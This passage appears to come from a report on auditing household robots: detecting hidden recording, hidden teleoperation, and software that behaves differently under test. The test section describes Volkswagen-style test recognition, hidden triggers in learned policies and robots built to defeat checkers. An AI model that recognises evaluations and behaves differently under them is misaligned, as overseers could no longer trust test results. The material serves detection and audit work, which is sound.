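Constant-rate traffic also hides the timing. The robot sends packets at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy packets. This cut accuracy to about 30%, and the paper suggests that the remaining accuracy came from the total duration of each action. It also multiplied bandwidth use by 478, although the paper is inconsistent about the interval that produced this figure.

Few makers would accept that much overhead for everything a robot sends. Hiding a single recording adds much less, since the maker can split it into pieces the size of ordinary telemetry. An auditor who finds padding can't treat it as evidence of wrongdoing, because padding also protects the household from neighbours who might snoop on its traffic. The total volume of traffic still limits how much the robot could have sent, as it did with the G1.

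### Detecting an active microphone

Traffic analysis cannot show whether a microphone is on if the robot doesn't transmit the sound. *TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) looks for radio emissions from the microphone's wiring instead. A digital microphone needs a clock signal, a regular electrical pulse, to turn sound into numbers. In the laptops tested, the clock ran at about 2 to 6 million pulses a second, and most devices stop it when nothing is recording. Cables and connectors leak part of the signal, which a small probe on the casing can pick up. To calibrate the method for each model, the user first scans the device with the microphone on and off and looks for a frequency that appears only when the microphone is on.

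| Devices | Clock signal found | Active microphone detected | Inactive microphone correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 27 of 30 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Phones, tablets, webcams and smart speakers | 21 of 40 | 86.2% | 100% |

The percentages cover only the devices in which the researchers found the signal. The three laptops in which they did not find it were all MacBooks, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the aluminium case and short cables weaken the leak.

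The laptops' speakers were silent in the main test. Playing sound started the same clock signal in 20 of the 27 laptops, and with the speaker on, TickTock correctly identified an inactive microphone only 26.2% of the time on average. Newer laptops did better, at 83.4%. A robot that talks could cause the same false alarms. Four of the eight smart speakers tested kept their clock signal on even when they weren't recording, and a robot that waits for spoken commands could do the same. TickTock also cannot distinguish sound that a device saves from sound that it immediately discards.

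Calibration becomes a problem if the auditor distrusts the maker. If a robot keeps recording after its app reports that the microphone is off, the clock signal appears in both the "on" and "off" scans, and TickTock rejects it as irrelevant. The auditor could get a true "off" scan by disconnecting the microphone in a second robot, but that requires opening the robot.

Researchers at the University of Florida (2025) used radio leakage from microphones to recover speech, most successfully from laptops. They say shorter cables or small changes to the audio processing would greatly reduce the leakage. Owners have good reason to want those changes, even though an auditor would lose evidence.

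### Power and motor noise

A robot's power use may reveal little about its movements. *Data-Driven Energy Modeling of Industrial IoT Systems* (2025) reports that a small Dobot arm drew about 16 watts at rest and about 16.5 watts when moving, at every speed and acceleration tested and with loads from zero to 730 grams. Switching on its suction pump raised the figure to about 22 watts, so a power meter could show when the pump was on but could hardly show whether the arm was moving.

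A humanoid's larger motors would probably produce clearer differences. But it walks on battery power, so a meter at the wall socket measures only its charging.

Motors and circuits also emit radio noise, which *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (2022) used to infer the movements of another small arm. According to the paper, a larger robot may need measurements at different frequencies.

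### Checking reported movement

External measurements are more convincing for checking whether a robot's movement log is true. Someone who takes over an industrial robot can replay old sensor data while the arm does something else, and the log will look normal.

An early defence, *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), infers from sensor readings which commands the robot carried out and compares them with the planned ones. It also checks whether the sensors agree with one another, for example whether a wheel sensor and a laser scanner give the same position for the robot. But all of these sensors belong to the robot, and someone who controls them all can make them agree on a false position.

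*ViSTR-GP* (2025) uses an overhead camera that the robot's controller cannot influence. The system estimates the arm's joint angles from the camera's images and compares them with the angles the robot reports. The tests used a real robot with replayed data. The method can detect only differences larger than the camera's own error, and it works only if the camera is protected from tampering.

Force can be checked in a similar way. If a robot's log records a gentle touch of 5 newtons but a sensor under the cup measures 40, either the log or the robot's own sensors are wrong.

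*RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether a robot has completed tasks, such as grasping a bottle during sterility tests in medical laboratories, and produces an audit trail. It was not designed to audit hidden internal states. The robot supplies the data about its actions. The developers plan a mode in which the system only observes motion and sensor data, but had not yet integrated the software for it. A laboratory that trusts its robot can use the system to catch failed grasps, but an auditor who suspects the robot's data needs other sensors.

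### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an auditor has a detector that catches 97% of hidden recordings and gives a false alarm in 3% of the minutes without one. It monitors a robot for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and the robot secretly records in 10 of them. All of these numbers are invented. On average, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with a hidden recording | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
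| Minutes without one | 299.7 | 9,690.3 | 9,990 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is 9.7 ÷ (9.7 + 299.7), or about 3%, so the auditor would have to investigate roughly 32 alarms to find one recording. The weekly total wouldn't help much either. This robot would cause about 309 alarms, and a robot that made no such recordings would cause about 300, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 17.

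A milder version of this occurred when Shah and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise only one of the seven movements. It found 99% of the instances of that movement and rejected 92% of the others. But the others were much more common, so only 54% of the movements it picked out were the right kind.

The false-alarm rate in the invented example would have to fall from 3% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be right. The auditor could also require a second detector, such as a microphone probe, to give an alarm in the same minute. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, about 51% of the joint alarms would be right. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a robot that answers a question aloud sends data and switches on its speaker at the same moment, which could set off both detectors without any hidden recording.

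## How can an outsider tell whether a person is controlling the robot?

An auditor who sees a robot exchange data with a distant server during a chore still has to find out whether a person is at the other end and, if so, how much of the robot's behaviour they control.

### From full control to occasional advice

In full teleoperation, a person decides every movement. Smartmania describes an early press trial of 1X's NEO in which someone wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot this way. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

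In shared control, a person operates part of the robot, such as the arms, while software handles the rest. A remote worker may instead send single commands, such as to move back a little, or only answer the robot's questions and let its software act on the answers. An unaided robot gets no outside help while it works.

Makers of automated vehicles call it remote driving when a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates, and remote assistance when that person only supplies information or advice.

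A robot without an operator may be making decisions, or it may be replaying a stored motion such as a dance, which requires little intelligence. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a blog post that draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, lists pre-programmed motion as a separate type of control, alongside autonomous and teleoperated control.

The word "autonomous" obscures these differences. Software can run a robot's legs while a person moves its arms, and the person may disconnect a minute later. To be accurate, the label would have to describe one function over one period, but companies apply it to whole products. A buyer wants to know how many chores the robot can do without help, while a guest is more likely to care whether a stranger is watching. A remote adviser who never steers the robot may see as much as an operator who does. The label can also mislead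 accident investigators, because the decision that caused the harm may have come from someone who only answered a question.

### Optimus, NEO and IRON

Tesla let guests mingle with its Optimus humanoids at an event in Burbank, California, on 10 October 2024. The robots poured drinks, chatted and played rock, paper, scissors. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed people who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of these interactions, while the robots walked using AI. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on the webcast, and the company did not immediately respond to questions. Electrek (2024) had already published a similar account from a guest, Robert Scoble, who said an engineer at the event had told him.

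A video also shows an Optimus bartender saying that a human was assisting it. All of this is good evidence that people helped at least some of the robots. It doesn't show which words and gestures came from a person, or how many robots each employee handled. Gene Munster, an investor who was there, said he had been "fooled".

A year later, Musk wrote that a video of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated". Fortune (2025) recalled the remark that December, after an Optimus fell during a demonstration. Even if Musk was right that nobody was steering the robot live, an outsider can't tell from his statement how far it was repeating a fixed routine. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits, so a person may have performed the movements beforehand.

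1X tells its customers about its remote operators, but its wording could still be confusing. *NEO Home Robot*, the launch statement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), includes the heading "Operates Autonomously" but also offers scheduled sessions with a remote expert. In *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, a Spanish article published by Xataka in August 2026, the company's chief executive admits that if a robot must do everything perfectly from the first day, it will need some teleoperation. He expects teleoperation never to disappear, and he steers a NEO himself to attend meetings when he travels.

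He also describes operators stepping in when the robot's own model fails. Since owners have to schedule and admit each expert, these interventions may happen outside customers' homes. A buyer would want 1X to confirm this. The company's statements show that human help is part of the product, but not how many of the robot's working hours depend on it.

When XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, unveiled its IRON humanoid on 5 November 2025, the robot walked so naturally that many viewers insisted there was a woman inside. According to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*, the company released a video of the robot's inner workings the next morning. That evening, staff switched the robot on in front of an audience and cut open the covering of one leg. newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025) adds that IRON then walked off the stage.

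According to Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike*, some sceptics replied that the suit could contain a person with a prosthetic leg. The idea is far-fetched, but opening the leg shows only what is in the leg. Opening the torso and head as well would have ruled out a person inside, but not an operator backstage or a stored walking routine. Cutting the robot open also could not test XPeng's claim, reported by Live Science, that IRON's AI interprets what the robot sees and responds physically without first translating it into language.

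### What the car companies told Senator Markey

The most detailed public information about remote staff concerns automated vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, and his office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. They disclosed more about other matters, and some gave further details in follow-up correspondence.

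| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay between vehicle and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
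| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

The companies avoided the question about frequency in different ways. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Tesla didn't answer the question and later mentioned trade secrets. Waymo called the figures confidential but added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human answers.

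Waymo did disclose enough to set a rough upper limit. It has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, about half of its agents are in the Philippines, and its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. The agents' total time on duty is

70 agents × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 42 million seconds a week,

or at most about 10.6 seconds per mile. Even at 60 mph a mile takes 60 seconds, so a staff of this size could not be driving the fleet. But if an average answer takes ten seconds, the agents could be giving anything from almost none to about one per mile. The staffing figures rule out continuous remote driving and leave the question of frequency open.

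Even occasional advice can matter a great deal. The companies told Markey that their vehicles ignore unsafe suggestions, but his office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation which found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent before illegally passing a school bus with its stop sign extended. The agent did not steer the car, so by the industry's definition it was driving itself, but an investigator who examined only the driving software would have missed part of the cause.

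Markey (2026) asked the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate remote assistance. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of four new crash reports from Tesla to NHTSA was classified as a remote operator collision. The public can therefore learn about some crashes that involved a remote operator, but not how many uneventful remote sessions took place for each crash. A new California law will require remote drivers to be in the United States from July 2028. Companies must also report data under the law, including crashes and obstructions, but CalMatters' summary of it, *SB 1246* (2026), does not list routine interventions.

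### A supervised disconnection test

The most direct test for a live operator is to cut all the robot's outside connections and see whether it can still do the job. 1X lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G among NEO's connections, so switching off the home router could still leave the robot connected to the company over 5G. Turning off the radios in the robot's settings requires trusting the maker's software. A shielded room, whose metal walls block radio waves, is more reliable. The auditor can check the shielding by trying to connect to the robot from outside the room.

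Nobody from the company should be in the shielded room, because shielding doesn't block signals sent from inside it. Operators are sometimes nearby. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that when Musk announced robotaxis without a safety monitor on board, Tesla appeared to have people watching from a car behind.

If the robot completes its task in the shielded room, nobody outside steered it during that run. If it stops, the auditor learns much less. Motional and Nuro design their vehicles to stop safely if the connection drops, and a humanoid with the same feature would stop even if no person had controlled it. The robot might also rely on a remote computer. NEO once needed outside software to interpret spoken requests, so cutting its link could have left it without instructions.

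The auditor can narrow this down by slowing the connection instead of cutting it. A limit of 50 kbit/s leaves room for text instructions and the regular signals that show a connection is alive, but hardly any for live video. A robot that keeps working under this limit probably doesn't depend on someone watching through its cameras. A robot that fails may need a human operator or a vision program on a server, since both use the video. Some systems also refuse to work over a poor connection. Tesla, for example, checks link quality before its cars accept direct control.

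A robot could also pass the offline test by replaying a stored movement. To rule this out, the auditor should bring new objects, choose their positions after closing the door, and move the cup once the arm has started to reach. A robot replaying a purely prerecorded movement would grasp at the spot where the cup used to be.

Failure with a new object doesn't prove that the robot normally has human help, because current robots often fail anyway. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The auditor therefore needs to compare many attempts with and without a connection, in random order. In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 connected trials and 11 of 20 offline ones. If the connection made no difference, at least 18 of the 29 successes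 would fall in the connected trials only about 1.5% of the time. This would be good evidence that the robot was getting help over the connection, but the help could come from a remote computer rather than a person.

Reaction times can help answer that question. With the link restored, the auditor makes the cup slide aside without warning and measures how soon the arm changes course. A remote operator can't respond until the video arrives, and the command then has to travel back. With Motional's delays, this takes 300 + 80 = 380 milliseconds. People need roughly 200 milliseconds more to start reacting to something they see, so the total is almost 0.6 seconds. Even with no transmission delay, an operator would still need those 200 milliseconds, so if the robot corrects its reach after 100, its own software must have made the correction.

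A slow response is weak evidence of a human operator, since software can be slow too. A fast response doesn't rule one out, because a person may choose the goal while the robot handles the last few centimetres by itself. The auditor should therefore also include surprises that require a new decision, such as swapping the requested cup for a different one. The order of network traffic gives another clue, because commands from outside must arrive before the movement they cause, while telemetry about the movement leaves afterwards. But a remote program's commands would arrive in the same order as a person's, and a maker can hide the pattern by sending dummy data.

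A robot that passes all of this can do the task alone. The company may still connect operators on ordinary days, perhaps to speed up the work or to collect training data. To find out, the auditor needs the operators' session logs, work schedules and other records. Some companies keep detailed records. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility records its agents' screens, but once a session ends it doesn't keep the raw data that was streamed to them.

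An auditor can test such records against known events. For NEO, the auditor could book ten expert sessions at random times and check whether 1X's log lists them all. A missing session would show that the log is incomplete. If all ten appear, the log covers booked sessions, but it might still omit an engineer's maintenance connection or sessions in which owners steer NEO, which they can do from anywhere with an app and a headset.

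Outsiders have already inspected at least one remote operation. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a site and checked whether the work of its remote agents counted as assistance rather than driving, according to Waymo. An industry consortium wrote the standard for this audit, and Aurora, a member, says it led the effort to define remote assistance.

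### What a useful disclosure would state

The number of interventions per hour is useful, but it doesn't measure how long a person is involved. One robot might need two five-second approvals an hour, while another might need two 20-minute sessions. The count is the same, but a person is involved for 10 seconds in the first case and 40 minutes in the second.

A better disclosure would separate advice, single commands and direct control, and give the time spent on each. To take an invented example, a company might report that its robots worked 10,000 hours in September, and that remote staff answered 3,000 questions and took direct control 150 times, with the periods of direct control totaling 90 hours. A buyer could then see that a person was directly controlling the robots 0.9% of the time. The company should also break the figures down by task, because an average could make a robot look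 fairly independent even if it folds every towel alone but needs help with every dishwasher.

People in the room need to know who can see and hear them. Motional told Markey that its agents receive only data from the exterior cameras and sensors, with no pictures or sound from the cabin. Household robots need an equally specific statement about which cameras and microphones an operator can use, whether anyone stores the recordings, where any blurring takes place, and which country the operator works in. The statement should also cover how a guest can tell that someone is connected and what the robot does when it loses the link.

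May Mobility is right that companies count interventions differently, but common definitions would solve that. Since Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests themselves, a company could report separately how many requests its robots made, how many a person answered, and how many answers changed what the robot did. Markey had already asked for something close to the third number.

The trade-secret objection is harder for outsiders to judge. Waymo argues that the numbers would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show how limited their systems are. Both could be true, since competitors and customers would read the same figures. A company could let an independent auditor check the full records and publish only yearly averages,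 without the breakdown by city and time of day that Waymo keeps private.

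## Can testing catch a robot that behaves differently when it is tested?

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In this test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the car stands on rollers in a laboratory. According to the EPA, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to judge whether a test was under way. A car on rollers can cover several kilometres without anyone turning the steering wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road. If the software detected a test, the car cleaned its exhaust properly. Otherwise it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases.

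Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference the year before by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens that had stayed within the emissions limit on rollers in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment was probably not at fault. The researchers could tell that the Volkswagens behaved differently outside the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen admitted to the software only after regulators had questioned the company for more than a year.

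A humanoid can recognise a test in more ways than a car can. Its cameras could detect the safety harness, its radio could detect the laboratory's Wi-Fi network, and the maker's servers could send it data identifying which customer account belongs to an auditor.

### What counts as software doping

Volkswagen's function is a clear case of software doping because the company hid it on purpose and against the interest of society. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) also gives everyday examples, including printers that won't accept compatible ink from other companies, laptops that won't charge from another company's charger, and phones that run faster when they detect a benchmark test.

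A user's interests can also conflict with society's. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) describes owners who reprogram their electric bikes to get around the legal speed limit. An owner who removed a humanoid's force limits would be doing much the same, and an auditor who blamed the maker would be wrong.

Intent is the hardest part of the definition of doping to establish. After an Apple update, iPhones that had been repaired at an unauthorised shop stopped working. The cause was a software fault, which Apple fixed, although it had looked like a punishment for using the shop. The same behaviour would have been doping if Apple had intended it. A test can't tell a fault from intended behaviour, so D'Argenio and colleagues leave intent out of their formal definitions and compare only what the software does.

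The simplest definition requires the same output for the same standard input, whichever compatible part the owner uses. It catches the printer but misses the diesel car, because the only standard inputs are those of the official test, and the car behaves correctly during that test.

The same paper describes a toy engine whose throttle x can go up to 2, but whose official test only uses values up to 1. The clean version always emits x/2, while the doped version emits x/2 up to x = 1 and x²/2 above that. Both emit 0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 2 the clean engine emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. To detect the difference, an auditor has to compare the official test with settings outside it, and needs a rule for how much the emissions may change.

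### Robust cleanness

D'Argenio and colleagues call that rule robust cleanness. It depends on a contract with five parts, which Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) write as follows:

- StdIn, the standard inputs, such as the official speed schedule
- d_In, a measure of the distance between two inputs
- d_Out, a measure of the distance between two outputs
- κᵢ, the input threshold
- κₒ, the output threshold

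Let S(i) be the set of outputs that the system can produce for an input i. The upper-bound condition is that for every standard input i, every other input i′ and every output o′ in S(i′), there must be an output o in S(i) such that, at every time step k:

if d_In(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κᵢ for all j ≤ k, then d_Out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κₒ.

While an input stays within the input threshold of a standard input, every output must stay within the output threshold of some standard output. The phrase "for all j ≤ k" means that this requirement ends once the input moves outside its threshold, even if it later returns.

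Suppose the approved test for a humanoid is to hand a cup to a person. The person's hand approaches at 20 cm per second in a room lit at 500 lux. Over many repetitions, the robot's peak grip force ranges from 11 to 13 newtons. For a hand speed v and a light level L, the contract measures the input distance as

d_In = max(|v − 20| ÷ 10, |L − 500| ÷ 200),

with an input threshold of 1. This covers hand speeds from 10 to 30 cm per second and light from 300 to 700 lux. The output distance is the difference in peak grip force, with a threshold of 4 newtons, so the robot may grip with anything from 7 to 17 newtons. All of these numbers are invented.

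| Variation | Hand speed | Light | Input distance | Peak grip | Distance from nearest standard grip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly faster and dimmer | 25 cm/s | 400 lux | 0.5 | 14 N | 1 N | Pass |
| Dimmer | 20 cm/s | 350 lux | 0.75 | 21 N | 8 N | Fail |
| Sudden snatch | 60 cm/s | 500 lux | 4 | 25 N | 12 N | No verdict |

The robot has broken the contract in the dimmer room, but this doesn't show that it recognises the approved test. Perhaps its cameras work badly in poor light and the policy compensates with a firmer grip. The auditor could lower the light in small steps to see whether the force rises gradually or jumps just outside the approved conditions. A jump would look more suspicious, but a gradual rise would not clear the maker, because software can also phase a function in gradually. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) point this out about exhaust cleaning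 in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Robust cleanness also has a lower-bound condition, which requires the robot to keep the behaviour it shows in the standard test. Suppose it always gripped with 8 newtons in the dimmer room. This satisfies the upper bound, since 8 is within 4 of 11. But it breaks the lower bound, because no grip in that room is within 4 newtons of the 13-newton grip. If the robot's behaviour varies by chance, testing can't establish whether it meets this condition, because it might have gripped harder on the next attempt.

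### How a bad contract gives the wrong verdict

If the output threshold in the handover example were 10 newtons instead of 4, the 21-newton grip would pass. A maker could get the same result by lowering the input threshold to 0.5, which would put a room at 350 lux outside the contract. But with an output threshold of 0.5 newtons, the robot would fail for gripping with 14 newtons when the hand came a little faster, even though that may be sensible behaviour.

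If the input threshold is too wide, a robot can also fail the test for being careful. D'Argenio and colleagues give the example of a smart battery that stops charging when another company's charger supplies too much current. Similarly, if the handover contract covered the sudden snatch, a robot could fail for tightening its grip to avoid dropping a hot drink.

Some contracts are impossible to satisfy. Suppose regulators approve two handover tests, one in which the robot grips with 8 newtons for a slow hand and one in which it grips with 20 for a fast hand. If a medium-speed hand falls within the input threshold of both, the grip must be at most 12 newtons to stay near the first standard output and at least 16 to stay near the second. No robot can do both, so a failure here would result from a flaw in the contract. Biewer and colleagues require auditors to rule out such contradictions before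 testing.

The choice of distance measure can also cause problems. In their car tests, Biewer and colleagues measured only differences in speed, so under the contract a drive in freezing weather would count as identical to one in summer if the speeds matched. Choosing a good measure is much harder for a robot that acts on camera images. A child's hand near the cup matters a great deal but changes far fewer pixels than switching on a lamp, which may not matter. An auditor would probably do better to measure physical conditions in the room than to compare images.

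Timing causes another problem, because people never repeat a movement exactly. If the person reaches for the cup half a second late, their hand is still when the standard schedule has it moving at 20 cm per second. The input distance is then 2, so the obligation ends and the robot passes whatever it does next. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by allowing small shifts in time as well as in value. In the paper's diesel tests, the revised definition flagged a case of doping that robust cleanness had missed. The shifts also need limits, because one version of the definition ignores the order of events. It could match a recording of the robot gripping and then releasing the cup with one of it releasing and then gripping the cup.

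Biewer and colleagues suggest that makers could publish their contracts or that authorities could set them. Publishing them would let buyers compare them. If a maker refuses to offer a contract, an auditor can choose very generous thresholds. If the robot violates even these, that is convincing evidence against it.

### A diesel car on rollers

For the 2019 paper, Biewer and colleagues put a Nissan NV200 Evalia on rollers and measured its exhaust with portable equipment. Their standard input was the 1,180-second New European Driving Cycle, the official European schedule at the time of the scandal. They set the input threshold at 15 km/h and the output threshold at 180 mg of NOx per kilometre.

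| Drive | Change to the speed schedule | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 180 | – | – |
| Power | Acceleration raised from 0.94 to 1.5 m/s² in four places | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| Sine | Speed swings up and down by 5 km/h in a regular wave | 584 | 404 | Fail |

A human driver could not follow these schedules exactly, so the researchers recorded the actual speeds and judged those. In both drives, the speed stayed within 15 km/h of that in the standard drive. An auditor could do the same in a handover test, using an independent camera to measure the actual speed of the person's hand.

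The wave more than tripled the NOx. Carbon dioxide fell slightly, from 189 to 182 grams per kilometre, which suggests that the engine burned a little less fuel, so the extra NOx is unlikely to have come from the engine working harder. The software controls a valve that feeds exhaust gas back into the engine to reduce NOx, and the researchers note that makers may be tempted to use this valve less because it can reduce performance. But their measurements don't show what the valve was doing.

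Emissions in the standard drive were more than twice the European laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. Biewer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of calibration and of the adjustments a manufacturer would make for an official test. They report only one result for each schedule, so readers can't tell how much emissions vary between identical drives. Ordinary variation might fully explain the 24 mg/km difference in the Power drive, but probably not the difference of 404 mg/km.

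### Searching for a failing input

The researchers designed the Power and Sine schedules by hand. A computer can search for failing inputs instead, if every run yields a score showing how close the system came to breaking the contract. For a simple test like the handover, the score is the output threshold minus the output distance, and any negative score is a violation. The 14-newton grip scores 4 − 1 = 3, and the 21-newton grip scores 4 − 8 = −4.

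Biewer and colleagues use a search that starts with one input, changes it at random and runs the system again. If the new score R′ is lower than the old score R, the program continues from the new input. If it is higher, the program still accepts the new input with probability

exp(−β(R′ − R)),

where β controls how fussy the search is. With β = 1, it accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time. Accepting some worse inputs keeps the search from getting stuck where every small change raises the score but a violation lies further away.

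The search needs several hundred runs, according to the 2023 paper. Five hundred runs of the European driving cycle would take a car about 164 hours on rollers. A handover takes perhaps a minute, including resetting the scene, so 500 of them would fit into a long working day. A robot that takes half an hour to load a dishwasher would need more than ten days of non-stop work to do it 500 times, and wear to its joints might change its behaviour during the test.

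To reduce the number of real runs, Biewer and colleagues propose recording the machine in ordinary use and training a model to predict its outputs from its inputs. A computer searches the model, which responds almost instantly, for the most suspicious input, and the auditor tries that input on the real machine. If the machine fails as predicted, the auditor has found a violation. Otherwise, the new recording improves the model and the search starts again.

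They carried out the first part of this plan with two Audi A6 diesels, one from 2020 and one from 2021. Their simple model predicted the NOx at a given speed and acceleration by averaging the values recorded within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of that point.

| Car | Predicted NOx on the standard cycle | Output threshold | NOx on the worst cycle found | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 86 mg/km | 88 mg/km | 182 mg/km | −8 |
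| 2021 model | 9 mg/km | 40 mg/km | 11 mg/km | 38 |

The older car's score is 88 − |86 − 182| = −8, so the model predicts a violation. For the newer car, 100 separate searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km. The researchers left confirming these predictions on the real cars to future work.

The model has weaknesses that matter for an audit. Its tolerance of 2 m/s² is so wide that it averages gentle braking with brisk acceleration. The recorded emissions also came through each car's diagnostic port, so the maker's own electronics supplied them.

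More seriously, even the standard-cycle figures are predictions from road trips. If a car cleaned its exhaust only on the official rollers, the trips would contain no examples of clean exhaust. The model would then predict dirty exhaust for the standard cycle too, and the difference that exposed Volkswagen's cheating would disappear. An auditor of robots should therefore run the approved test on the real machine, with an independent force sensor, and use the result as the standard output.

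A search of this kind works best when the score changes as inputs get closer to causing a violation. If the robot grips normally until it sees one particular pattern on a sleeve, every other input gets much the same score, so the scores can't guide the search toward that pattern. Learned policies can have hidden triggers like this even if nobody wrote a rule for them.

### Three hundred trials without a failure

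If a robot passes every test, an auditor will want to know how much that proves. The calculation is the same as for a sample of robots from a fleet, with independent trials in place of robots. If the robot fails in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If none of 300 trials fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

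A 1% failure rate can still mean frequent failures. At that rate, a robot that hands over 20 objects a day would fail about once every five days.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If the auditor ran all 300 trials in daylight with an adult present, the auditor would learn almost nothing about what the robot does at night or near a child. Repeating one handover 300 times with the same cup and person is more like measuring one situation precisely than sampling household life. The formula doesn't apply to the runs of an automated search, because each run depends on the one before.

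The calculation is least useful when the robot recognises the auditor, because the result is then the failure rate under observation. European regulators responded to the diesel scandal by replacing the old driving cycle with a more realistic one and adding emissions tests on public roads. An auditor could similarly buy a robot from an ordinary shop in a private person's name, place it in an occupied home and use everyday chores as trials.

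Suppose a robot fails in none of 300 laboratory trials but in 9 of 300 at home. If location made no difference, all nine failures would occur at home only about 0.2% of the time. But clutter, pets and bad lighting also make homes more difficult. To test whether the robot behaves differently because it recognizes the laboratory, the auditor can reproduce signs of the laboratory in the home. If the failures stop when someone gives the home network the laboratory's Wi-Fi name, clutter can't be the reason. The auditor also needs proof that the robot runs the same software version throughout.

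### What no checker can do for every robot

Any series of tests leaves out some situations, and access to a robot's program does not solve this problem in general. van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots*, prove that no checker can correctly work out in advance, for every robot, whether it will always follow a rule. Their results cover any non-trivial rule, meaning roughly one that a robot could either follow or break.

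One proof combines two versions of a robot's program, one that always follows a rule and one that sometimes breaks it. The robot starts with the version that always follows the rule. In each cycle of sensing, planning and acting, it also performs 100 steps of an unrelated calculation, and if the calculation ever finishes, the robot switches to the other version. To determine whether this robot will always follow the rule, a checker would have to know whether the calculation ever finishes. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The proof assumes that the robot's memory can grow without limit, because the calculation may keep needing more.

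Real robots have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also prove a result for them. In this result, robots send each other instructions, and a checker predicts whether an instruction will follow the rule. Before a robot sends an instruction to another robot with the same program, it runs the checker to predict what it is about to do. It then sends a forbidden instruction if the checker predicts that it will follow the rule, and a permitted one if the checker predicts that it will break the rule, so the checker is wrong either way.

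The proof requires a deterministic checker that always answers yes or no and is small and fast enough for a robot to run. The robots must also be able to read each other's programs and current states. If the robots have unlimited memory, the result extends to checkers of any size.

These theorems show that every checker of this kind must fail for some robot, and the robots in the proofs are built to defeat it. They don't rule out checking one particular robot. A checker that may answer "don't know" is also possible, and a regulator could refuse to approve any robot that gets this answer. A robot that defeats the checker could exist even if the checker were kept secret, but a maker would have to know how the checker works to build one on purpose, as Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test.

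The theorems also don't prevent anyone from detecting a violation after it happens. A force sensor in the cup can record a grip of 21 newtons even if no one predicted it. Engineers may also be able to enforce a rule outside the part of the robot that is hard to analyse. If separate electronics limit the current to the hand's motors so that the grip can never exceed 17 newtons, whatever the policy commands, an auditor can test that limit directly.

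## Can an auditor read what a learned policy is about to do?

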